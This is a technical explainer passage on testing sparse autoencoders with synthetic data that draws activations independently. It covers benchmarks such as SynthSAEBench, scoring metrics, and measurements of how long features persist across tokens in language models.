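# Independent draws and token order in tests of sparse dictionaries

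## What does it mean to test a dictionary on independently drawn activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger network into simpler parts. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each part will correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a language. Nobody knows beforehand which parts a language model really uses, so researchers often test SAEs on artificial data built from parts they chose themselves. The samples in these data are nearly always drawn independently of one another, whereas a language model's internal states follow the order of a text.

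### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. Much research on how these models work internally starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept a model uses corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. These directions are called features, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the few features active on its token.

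A layer with 768 numbers per token has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Models appear to represent many more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap a little, which is known as superposition. The same activation vector can then be a sum of features in infinitely many ways. But if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once, usually only one of those sums has few enough terms to be right. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that with a million features, of which 100 are active at a time, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to identify the active ones, while a linear readout would need about 20,000. That calculation assumes the feature directions are known, but in a real model they are unknown.

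An SAE has to find the directions from activation vectors alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation â of the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two offsets b. The function σ is in the simplest case a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training lowers the loss

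L = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S, weighted by λ, for using many latents. In a standard SAE the penalty is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). If all goes well, each column ends up pointing along one feature. No other token appears anywhere in the loss for a, and in this sense the SAE works token by token.

Most newer designs replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation vector and sets the others to zero. The number of active latents, called L0 in the literature, can then never exceed k. A BatchTopK SAE spreads the same budget over a whole training batch and keeps the largest values wherever in the batch they occur. One vector may get more than k latents and another fewer, while the average stays at k. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another, for instance the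 first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096, and each of them has to rebuild the activation vector by itself. Adding up their losses pushes common, general concepts into the earliest latents. (BatchTopK does let vectors compete with one another during training, but the batch is an unordered pool and neighbours in a text have no special standing in it.)

### Planting the answer

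An SAE can bring its reconstruction loss to about zero with a dictionary that matches none of the true features, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On a language model, nobody could tell such a dictionary from a good one by the loss alone. A recovery test avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the true features. The experimenter chooses a set of feature directions, generates activation vectors from them, trains a dictionary on those vectors alone, and then compares what the dictionary learned with the chosen directions.

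The generator, the procedure that produces the vectors, nearly always has the same core. For each feature i it decides whether the feature fires (z_i = 1) or not (z_i = 0), with firing probability p_i. It draws a magnitude m_i for the features that fire. Then it adds up the directions d_i:

a = Σ z_i m_i d_i + b

where b is a constant offset, often zero. Suppose there are three features at right angles, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1). If features 1 and 2 fire with magnitudes 5 and 4, the activation vector is (5, 4, 0). The generator then forgets this vector and starts again, some millions of times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace the recipe to the Bernoulli–Gaussian model of the older dictionary-learning literature, so called because a weighted coin toss (a Bernoulli variable) settles whether each feature fires and a Gaussian its magnitude.

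### SynthSAEBench, step by step

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because earlier synthetic tests were small, differed from paper to paper and left out much of what makes real activations hard. It is the fullest current version of the recipe. The standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions are chosen at random and then moved slightly apart, but a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour still averages about 0.15 (0 would be a right angle, 1 the same direction).

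Firing rates follow a Zipfian curve, in which a few features are very common and most are rare. They run from 0.4 for the most common feature down to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator uses a Gaussian copula to decide which features fire together. It draws a normally distributed number g_i for each feature i, with correlations among these numbers, and the feature fires if g_i exceeds the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where p_i is the feature's firing rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is about 0.25 for a rate of 0.4 and about 3.3 for a rate of 0.0005. Each feature keeps its own rate, but two features with positively correlated numbers fire together more often than they would by chance. A full table of correlations among 16,384 features would be unwieldy, so the generator builds each g_i from 25 random numbers shared by all features, plus noise specific to that feature.

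The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, with four children to a node and three levels below the root. For example, "golden retriever" might sit under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be active at a time. Both rules make the children rarer, so the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate. Average magnitudes range from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones, and a child's magnitude rises and falls with its parent's. On average, 34 features are active in a vector.

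Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training a dictionary of 4,096 latents on 200 million such vectors. They deliberately make the dictionary too small for the features, reasoning that SAEs for real language models are always too small as well.

### How to score a dictionary

The usual score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopted from work on independent component analysis. It starts from the absolute cosine similarity between every latent's direction w_j and every feature's direction d_i. An assignment procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and the MCC is the average over the pairs:

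MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(w_j, d_i)|

with n the number of latents or of features, whichever is smaller.

In the earlier example of three features at right angles, a dictionary might learn w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₃ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The first latent matches feature 1 exactly, the other two blend features 1 and 2, and none points towards feature 3. The best one-to-one pairing matches w₁ with d₁ at 1.0, w₂ with d₂ at 0.8 and w₃ with d₃ at 0, for an MCC of 0.6. If each latent were instead paired with its nearest feature, the average would be 0.87 and the missing feature would not lower the score.

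A second score measures whether latents fire when their matching features are active. Suppose feature 2 is active in four of ten activation vectors, and the latent w₂ fires in five, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. SynthSAEBench compares each latent with its best-matching feature and averages F1 over all latents. Several latents can share a best match, as w₁ and w₃ share feature 1 in the example, so the benchmark also reports what share of latents have a best match of their own.

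Neither score depends on the order of the activation vectors. The MCC does not use them, and shuffling the ten vectors would not change any count in the F1 calculation.

On SynthSAEBench, the best of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which learn from labelled examples of each feature firing, reached 0.974 on the same activations, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit what remains unexplained, reconstructed the activation vectors best but scored badly on both F1 and MCC.

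The best MCC was 0.78, according to a later blog post by one of the benchmark's makers, *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. In that post, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the benchmark in a loop with light human steering and raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. A reader who had tried something similar reported an F1 of 0.989. The post's author suspects that part of the gain comes from tuning to this one synthetic model, and had no decisive evidence of improvement on real language models. To see how far a perfect encoder could get, the author also trained a decoder of 4,096 columns on the true feature activity, and it reached an MCC of only about 0.87. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a dictionary that copied the first 4,096 features would score 1.0. The trained decoder scores lower because it minimises reconstruction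 error with too few latents, and each latent reduces that error by pointing slightly towards features that have no latent of their own.

### Independence inside a vector and independence between vectors

The word "independent" covers two separate assumptions in this literature, and it is easy to take one for the other.

If the features within a vector are independent, knowing that "dog" is active on a token doesn't help predict whether "animal" is active on the same token. SynthSAEBench drops this assumption and uses the copula and the trees to make features depend on each other.

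Independence between vectors concerns successive tokens. It holds if knowing everything about one activation vector says nothing about the next, or, written out for T vectors, if

P(a₁, a₂, …, a_T) = P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(a_T)

with the same distribution P throughout. Drawing vectors in this way is independent sampling, and P is the single-token distribution, which describes what activation vectors look like when their order and position play no part. SynthSAEBench keeps this assumption in full. For every vector it draws the 25 shared numbers, the private noise and the magnitudes anew, and nothing carries over.

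Because the benchmark draws each vector independently, its most common feature, which fires in about 40 percent of vectors, stays active for an average of only 1/(1 − 0.4), or roughly 1.7, vectors at a time. The rarest features have a 1-in-2,000 chance of firing on each vector, even right after they have fired. In real text, a feature for "this passage is in French" would probably stay active for sentences at a time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that feature signals in real language models last longer in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

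Neither assumption implies the other. A generator could make each feature persist and recur over time with no link between features. Such generators with memory exist, but the standard benchmark is not one of them. In the appendix on limitations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention concepts that may not be linear directions, simplified correlations and hierarchies, settings that nobody knows how to choose, and "unknown unknowns", but they do not mention token order.

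The choice of independent draws matters most for dictionaries that use earlier tokens to interpret the current one. Under independent sampling, the earlier vectors hold no information about which features are active now, so these dictionaries can at best match an equally good token-by-token SAE, however useful they might be on text.

### Other generators of 2025 and 2026

SynthSAEBench draws each activation vector independently of the others. The methods sections of other recent studies describe the same procedure, whatever the study is about.

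Song and colleagues studied whether SAEs trained from different random starting points agree. Their generator picks three features at random for each sample and gives them independent Gaussian values. On these data, a TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97, and a standard SAE reached 0.63. The benchmark of Tang and colleagues draws a new on–off mask and new magnitudes for each sample. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by planting 32 times as many features as dimensions. A TopK SAE found 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common, but 43 percent when their frequencies varied widely. With varied frequencies, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka SAEs found 7 to 9 percent, although all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations.

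Three studies from the second half of 2026 follow the same pattern. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses toy models in which features fire independently. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, select features separately for each sample in 16 settings that differ in the number of features and how uneven their firing rates are. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, add two random directions per sample to study how input scaling changes what an SAE learns.

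| Generator | Features / dimensions | Which features fire in a vector | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 / 8 | three at random | Gaussian |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 / 768 | each independently, silent 99% of the time | shifted exponential |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 / 100 | each independently, 20 on average | log-normal |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 / 768 | correlated and hierarchical, 34 on average | Gaussian, cut off at zero |
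| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | 10–100 / 50 and 500–5,000 / 1,000 | each independently, 20% of the time | always 1 |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072–12,288 / 768 | each independently, 60 on average | log-normal |
| Xiao and Wilson | 16 / 8 | two at random | non-negative weights |

The scores in these studies are not interchangeable. Korznikov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest latent without requiring a one-to-one match. Xiao and Wilson require one-to-one matches and keep the sign of the cosine, because a direction and its opposite mean different things when magnitudes cannot be negative. Choi and colleagues use the abbreviation MCC for a different quantity, the correlation between true and estimated magnitudes.

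Some researchers have dropped the assumption that features within a vector are independent, but still draw each vector independently of the others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues first draw a set of active features and then their values, and they keep certain pairs out of the training data to test the dictionary on new combinations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an earlier study from the SynthSAEBench team, has features fire according to a random correlation matrix. When one feature tended to fire with others, the latents for those others picked up a share of its direction, and the share was negative if the feature tended to be absent when the others fired. Without correlation, there was no mixing.

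Recovery is therefore sensitive to the generator. Changing how features co-fire alters the directions an SAE learns, and so does changing the number of planted features. When Choi and colleagues tripled the number of features, the similarity between a TopK dictionary and the true one fell from 0.98 to 0.23. Researchers have varied these properties one by one, but they cannot vary token order with any of the generators in the table.

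### Why researchers draw independently

One reason to draw activations independently is speed. No vector depends on the one before it, so a generator can produce thousands in parallel. SynthSAEBench generates about 300,000 vectors a second on a single graphics processor, and training an SAE on the recommended 200 million takes 15 to 20 minutes. By comparison, properly testing one design change on a real language model can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, according to *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*.

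Independent draws also make experiments less noisy. Every vector is a new sample from the same distribution, so averages converge quickly. In SynthSAEBench, the spread between five training runs is too small to see on a graph for most designs. The usual tests on real models are much noisier, and Chanin found two on which SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. A simple generator also lets the experimenter change one property while keeping the rest fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, Matching Pursuit SAEs learned to exploit the overlap, reconstructing the activations better but recovering the features less well. A generator whose draws depended on earlier ones would have more settings to choose, and there would be little agreement on their values.

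The remaining reason is that mathematical results on when a dictionary can be recovered from sparse sums of its elements suit this kind of data. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem that uses the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active entries produce the same vector. By this theorem, a suitable collection of k·C(m, k)² sparse vectors determines a dictionary of m elements, apart from the order and scaling of its columns, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements out of m. For their own experiment, with 16 features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 vectors. They still reached 0.97 with 50,000, so they needed fewer than the formula gives. Such theorems require many different combinations of active features, which independent draws easily provide.

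The theorem is about a collection of vectors, and its statement does not depend on the order of the columns in the data matrix. The training objective of an SAE does not depend on order either, and *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that this conflicts with how activations in language models depend on their context.

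## How much do features in language models depend on earlier tokens?

A language model's activations depend strongly on earlier text, but the size of the effect varies with how researchers measure it. The 500 preceding activation vectors can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one, but knowing which latents fired one token earlier reduces an SAE's error by less than 1 percent. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how long a single feature stays active.

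### Persistence, recurrence and gradual change

A feature can depend on earlier tokens in more than one way. The table tracks three imagined features through the text "Noriega spoke. The crowd listened. Noriega left." Each word and each full stop counts as one token.

| Feature | Noriega | spoke | . | The | crowd | listened | . | Noriega | left | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech is under way | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
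| The name "Noriega" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance into the text | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The speech feature shows persistence. It switches on once, stays on for seven tokens and then switches off. The name feature shows recurrence. It switches off straight after the first token but switches on again seven tokens later, and a text that has mentioned Noriega once is much more likely than other texts to mention him again. The distance feature changes gradually and never switches on or off. Comparing neighbouring tokens would detect the dependence in the speech and distance features but miss it in the name feature.

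### Repetition in the text itself

Linguists measured how often words recur long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church (2000) split Associated Press news stories into halves and counted which words appeared in both. In 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5 percent of all stories, but in 56 percent of those whose first half had already mentioned hostages. For "Noriega", the figures were 0.8 and 71 percent. If writers drew their words independently, the two percentages would be about equal. Church also found that a word's overall frequency hardly affects how often it returns. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent, but they returned in 27 and 5 percent of cases, respectively.

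Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured the gaps between successive uses of 2,128 common words in an online discussion group about evolution. If each use of a word were independent of the last, the share of gaps longer than τ words would fall exponentially. The real gaps followed a stretched exponential,

F(τ) = exp(−a τ^β)

where a is set by the word's overall frequency, β = 1 is the independent case, and a smaller β means tighter bursts with longer lulls between them. "Theory" and "also" each appeared about once in 820 words, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". In the model behind this curve, the chance of using a word again falls in proportion to t^−(1−β), where t is the distance since its last use. Another "theory" is therefore about 12 times as likely 100 words after the last one as 10,000 words after it. For "also", the ratio is only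 2. Names tended to have the tightest bursts and logical words such as "hence" the loosest.

A model may represent a text with features that match no single word. But a feature that fires on a particular name will fire in bursts because the name appears in bursts, and a generator that matches only the feature's overall firing rate leaves those bursts out.

### Whole activation vectors

*Priors in Time* looks for dependence in the activations of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, as the models read documents from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. It focuses on whether the activations are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same at every position in a text.

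Researchers computed autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between the activation vector at one position and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given lag differed noticeably from position to position. As a control, they built a stationary surrogate by replacing every similarity at a given lag with the average for that lag. Similarity at each lag is therefore the same at every position in the surrogate, so comparing it with the original data shows that the dependence changes along a text. The comparison does not show how much dependence there is, because the surrogate keeps the average similarity at each lag.

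High cosine similarity can also arise without any dependence. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a shared mean vector of length 3 and a new random vector of length 1, and the random vectors are all at right angles to the mean and to each other. Any two activation vectors then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, even if they come from different books.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, offer a way to separate such a shared mean from what belongs to a text. They write the activation vector at position t of text c as

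a_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part pos_t is the average at position t across texts, minus μ, and the context part ctx_c is the average over text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the context parts formed clusters that matched documents or topics, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. So some information about the topic lasts through a text, even after subtracting the shared mean. The position part followed a smooth curve, so it changed gradually in the sense of the table above. It was large in GPT-2 but much smaller in Llama 2.

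The figure of 80 percent comes from a projection test in *Priors in Time*, which does subtract a mean. For each current vector, the paper computes the weighted sum of the preceding w vectors that is closest to it. If the preceding vectors all lie along the first axis, for instance, the closest weighted sum to (3, 4, 0) is (3, 0, 0), which has 9 of the 25 units of squared length. The paper then divides the variance of these projections across texts by the variance of the original vectors. With 500 preceding tokens, this share was as high as 80 percent.

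Some of the 80 percent would arise by chance. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 unrelated directions would capture about 22 percent of a random vector. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so 500 vectors from another document would probably capture more. The 80 percent is the share of the current vector that lies in directions the text has already used. A forecast from the earlier vectors alone would do worse, because the projection uses the current vector to choose its weights.

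The last measurement in the study compares different texts at the same position. The researchers scaled the activation vectors to length 1, averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, and took the inverse as an estimate of intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in use:

dimension at position t = 1 / average of cos²(a_t, a′_t)

If the vectors fall equally often along four directions at right angles to each other, a quarter of the pairs have a squared cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the estimate is 4. The researchers' estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant in another surrogate, where they shuffled the positions within each text.

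They interpret the rise as a sign that a model needs more concepts to represent a longer context. A weakening shared mean could also cause the rise, because an average cosine similarity of 0.5 caps the estimate at 4, however many features are active. Under either explanation, activations late in a text have a different distribution from early ones. SynthSAEBench also leaves out this difference.

### How long the signal of a single latent lasts

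Whole-vector measurements add up the contributions of all features, so the same autocorrelation could come from many features that persist briefly or a few that persist for a long time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* therefore measures latents one by one. It trains BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open model.

For a latent j whose decoder direction, scaled to length 1, is d_j, the projection p_j(t) = d_j · a_t measures how far the activation vector at token t points along that direction. The empirical persistence at lag τ is

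R_j(τ) = (E[p_j(t+τ) | j active at t] − E[p_j]) / (E[p_j(t) | j active at t] − E[p_j])

where E stands for an average over tokens. Suppose a latent's projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 on tokens where the latent is active, and 2 sixteen tokens after those. Then R(16) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, so a quarter of the rise is left after sixteen tokens. A score of 0 means that the projection is back to its usual level. Because the formula subtracts the overall average, a mean vector shared by all tokens does not raise the score.

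We would expect some persistence within a sentence because its words are related. To test whether any persistence extends beyond the sentence, the researchers made control documents by joining sentences from different Pile documents, never putting two sentences from the same source next to each other. Each sentence stays intact, but the document has no continuing subject.

In natural documents, the median score fell roughly as τ^−0.32 and was clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag in the study. In the control, which jumbled unrelated sentences together, the decay exponent was between 0.87 and 0.92, and the score reached about zero well before 512 tokens. On the fitted curves, a latent's score at lag 64 is about 26 percent of its lag-1 score in a natural document and about 2 percent in the control. Both SAE designs showed this gap. The gap is good evidence that signals along latent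 directions persist beyond a single sentence, although jumbled sentences are unusual input, and a model may also process them differently in other ways.

R is an average, so it can't be used to tell whether a signal persists or recurs. A score of 0.25 at lag 16 could mean that the signal is always at a quarter of its strength by then, or that it is back at full strength in one case out of four.

The study also tested whether earlier latents improve the reconstruction of the current activation vector. The researchers kept the trained SAE fixed and added a correction,

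â_corrected(t) = â(t) + Σ_j w_j f_j(t − τ) W_j

where f_j(t − τ) is the value of latent j τ tokens earlier, W_j is its column in the decoder, and w_j is a weight fitted separately for each lag. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on another 100. One token back, the correction removed 0.89 percent of the remaining error for the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia and 0.61 percent for the Matryoshka SAE. At 32 tokens, the gains were 0.22 and 0.13 percent. On Gemma, they fell from about 0.40 percent at one token to 0.02 percent at sixteen. Latents from the joined-sentence documents did not help at all.

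These gains are small. The BatchTopK SAE already explains 94 percent of the variance on Pythia, so removing 0.89 percent of the unexplained variance adds only about 0.05 percentage points. But the SAE's input is the current activation vector, which already contains whatever the model has kept from earlier tokens. The correction can only add what the SAE missed, so the gain can be small even if persistence is strong.

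### Different latents, different timescales

The one-token weights were positive for 76 to 91 percent of latents, depending on the model and the SAE. So for most latents, though not for a sizeable minority, activity on one token predicts that the reconstruction of the next token needs slightly more of the same direction.

The same study proposes a design that shows the spread more clearly. Each latent has a learned coefficient λ, the share of its previous value that it carries over to the next token. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 90 percent of latents were between about 0.03 and 0.46. The distribution has a long tail. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the word "In" at the start of a sentence had a λ of about 0.000002, while one for cosmology had 0.92. Larger models tended to have larger coefficients, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Latents with a higher λ also had higher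 scores on R, so the two measures agree on which latents are slow.

λ and R give different estimates of how long features last. With a λ of 0.46, the carried value more than halves at each token, and even at 0.92 it halves in about eight tokens, whereas R stays above zero for hundreds of tokens. This is probably because the language model keeps the earlier context in its activation vectors, so a latent can become active again from the current vector alone. A coefficient learned this way is therefore a poor measure of how long a feature lasts in the model, but it is useful for identifying which latents last longer than others.

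### Latents that fire here and there

A latent for a broad concept may not stay active the whole time the concept is relevant. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observed that conceptual latents in token-by-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions across a text instead of varying smoothly from one token to the next. They present this as a reason to average activations over a whole conversation turn, not as a measured rate.

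A latent can fire intermittently even when the underlying signal persists. Suppose a latent fires when its projection exceeds 3, and the projection over five tokens is 5, 2, 2, 5, 2. The latent fires only on the first and fourth tokens, although the signal never drops to zero. A BatchTopK SAE can create further gaps because it limits the number of active latents. In these cases, a persistent signal would look like a recurring one if we only recorded when the latent fires.

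The gaps may follow the grammar of the text. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, slow latents were more likely than fast ones to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. Der and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's activation at a full stop contains a summary of the sentence before it. A latent for the topic might therefore fire once per sentence.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that ignores exact positions and so counts recurrence as well. A latent's persistence lift is how often it fires in both of two neighbouring chunks of a document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, minus how often it fires in both of two chunks from different documents. A latent that fires in both neighbouring chunks 30 percent of the time and in both unrelated chunks 10 percent of the time has a lift of 0.2. The language model reads the chunks separately, so the activations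 for the second cannot contain anything carried over from the first, and any lift must come from what the two passages have in common. As expected, an SAE trained to predict one chunk from the other had the highest lift.

Persistence and recurrence can both appear in one input. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an input that joins a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active latents mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between texts. Within the biology question, some activity rose and fell with each answer option. A few latents kept firing in later texts on unrelated subjects, perhaps because the model had retained some of the earlier context. The smoothness within each text is weak evidence about the model, because this SAE's training rewards similar latents on neighbouring tokens. The rise and fall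 with the answer options is harder to attribute to training.

### Position and slow change

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens and track position in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents whose values track the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence. Those tracking sentence and paragraph position were prominent before layer 10, while those tracking context position appeared throughout the model. Such a latent can have high autocorrelation even when nothing about the text's subject persists, because its next value depends almost entirely on position.

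The meaning of a direction can also shift. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identifies directions that separate factual from non-factual statements and follows them through conversations. Information that a model represented as factual at the start could end up on the non-factual side, and vice versa. This mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts generally stayed in place. Changing the activations along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A generator that only switches features on and off does not reproduce these shifts, in which the same piece of information moves along a direction as the context grows.

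### A lasting projection without a lasting feature

A latent in a real model may not match any feature. Even if it does, its projection also includes contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Suppose the directions for a name and for a topic have a cosine similarity of 0.3. A text mentions the name once, with magnitude 5, while the topic is active throughout with magnitude 4. The projection on the name's direction is 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 at the mention and 1.2 on every later token. If the average projection over all texts is close to 0, R is 1.2/6.2, or about 0.19, at every lag until the topic ends, even though the name feature was active on only one token.

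The joined-sentence control would not reveal the mistake. Joining unrelated sentences cuts off the topic too, so R falls to zero just as it would for a name feature that really persists. The reconstruction test has the same weakness. Adding a little of the name's direction on later tokens also adds a little of the topic's, so the fitted weight can be positive even though the name feature is off.

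This kind of overlap is likely in practice. A name often appears with its topic, and features that fire together get mixed in the learned directions, as in *Sparse but Wrong*. The gap between natural and joined documents therefore shows that something along a latent's direction persists after the sentence ends, but it may not be the feature that made the latent fire. Telling the two apart requires a record of when each feature was active, which is available only for planted features.

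## Can token order change what a token-by-token SAE learns?

Token order does not change the best possible solution for a token-by-token SAE, because the training loss is a sum over single activation vectors, which is the same in any order. Order can still affect training, because an SAE learns from one batch of vectors at a time. The text around a token matters more than order does, but the language model has encoded that context in the activation vector before the SAE receives it.

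### A loss that adds up over tokens

The case against SAEs in *Priors in Time* rests on reading the loss as a statement about probabilities, an approach that comes from computational neuroscience. Write f_t for the code at token t, meaning the full list of latent values. For a text of T tokens, training minimises

Σ ‖a_t − â_t‖² + λ Σ S(f_t)

In Bayesian terms, the best codes maximise the product of a likelihood (how probable the activations are, given the codes) and a prior (how probable the codes are before anyone has seen the activations). Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms. The squared error then corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior, so

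P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ S(f_t)) = exp(−λS(f₁)) × … × exp(−λS(f_T))

This prior has one factor of the same form per token, so it models the codes as independent draws from a single distribution (Proposition 4.1). The number of active latents therefore also follows the same distribution at every position, independently of the numbers at other positions.

Suppose a latent fires with value 1 on three tokens of a text and the penalty is λ times the L1 norm. The latent contributes a factor of exp(−3λ) to the prior, whether the three tokens are next to each other or hundreds of tokens apart. If features persist, the latent should be much more likely to fire on three neighbouring tokens than on three distant ones, so the prior is wrong as a description of language.

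The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK is harder to handle because it fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so the number for one vector depends on the others. If a batch of two vectors must average two active latents and one vector has three, the other can have only one. The proof avoids this dependence by treating the whole text as one batch and replacing the fixed average with a penalty on each token. This makes little difference for large batches.

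An independent prior does not make the codes independent. The encoder computes each code from the current activation vector, so two identical vectors get identical codes whatever the prior. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its long-lasting signals lay along latent directions from ordinary SAEs.

### Shuffling leaves the best solution unchanged

Let ℓ(a; θ) be the loss on one activation vector for an SAE with parameters θ. The expected average loss over a text is

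E[(1/T) Σ ℓ(a_t; θ)] = (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(a_t; θ)] = E_P[ℓ(a; θ)]

where P is the single-token distribution, pooled over all positions. The first step holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. Only P is left on the right-hand side. Two sources of activations with the same P therefore give every SAE the same expected loss, and the same SAEs are best for both.

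Two sources each produce texts of two tokens, and each token's activation vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). In the first source, a fair coin toss decides the first vector, and the second always repeats it. In the second source, a separate fair coin toss decides each vector. Half of all vectors are (1, 0) in both sources, so an SAE with a loss of 0.2 on (1, 0) and 0.6 on (0, 1) has an expected loss of 0.4 in both, even though only the first source has any persistence between tokens.

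The same goes for a fixed dataset, since shuffling its activation vectors only rearranges the terms of a sum. This applies only to shuffling done after the language model has computed the activations, because shuffling the input words would change the activations themselves.

Statisticians often fit dependent data as if the observations were independent, an approach called "working independence". The resulting objective is a simple kind of composite likelihood. If the model of a single observation is right and there are enough unrelated groups of observations, the estimate is usually consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as data accumulate. But it can need more data than an estimate that accounts for the dependence.

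Suppose a feature is active throughout a text with probability p and otherwise inactive throughout, and we estimate p from two texts, one with 1 token and one with 100. If we count every token equally, the long text gets 100/101 of the weight and the estimate has variance 0.98 p(1 − p). If we count each text equally, the variance is 0.5 p(1 − p). Both estimates are unbiased, but counting tokens equally gives about twice the variance because it ignores the fact that the feature stays the same throughout a text.

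For SAEs, the guarantee is weaker. With enough data, training at best finds the dictionary that minimises the expected loss under P, which may not be the true dictionary. Tang and colleagues and *Sparse but Wrong* showed this with independently drawn vectors. The problem doesn't come from ignoring token order, so training on text in order doesn't fix it.

A recovery test with independent draws can therefore evaluate a token-by-token SAE fairly, as long as the generator's single-token distribution is realistic.

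### Nearby vectors are not neighbouring tokens

The preprint of *Priors in Time* also shows, in Proposition 4.2, what happens when an SAE is allowed too few latents. The proposition assumes that activation vectors lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions around some point, and that the SAE uses K latents per vector. If K is smaller than m and the SAE still reconstructs the vectors accurately, some vectors close to that point must use different sets of latents.

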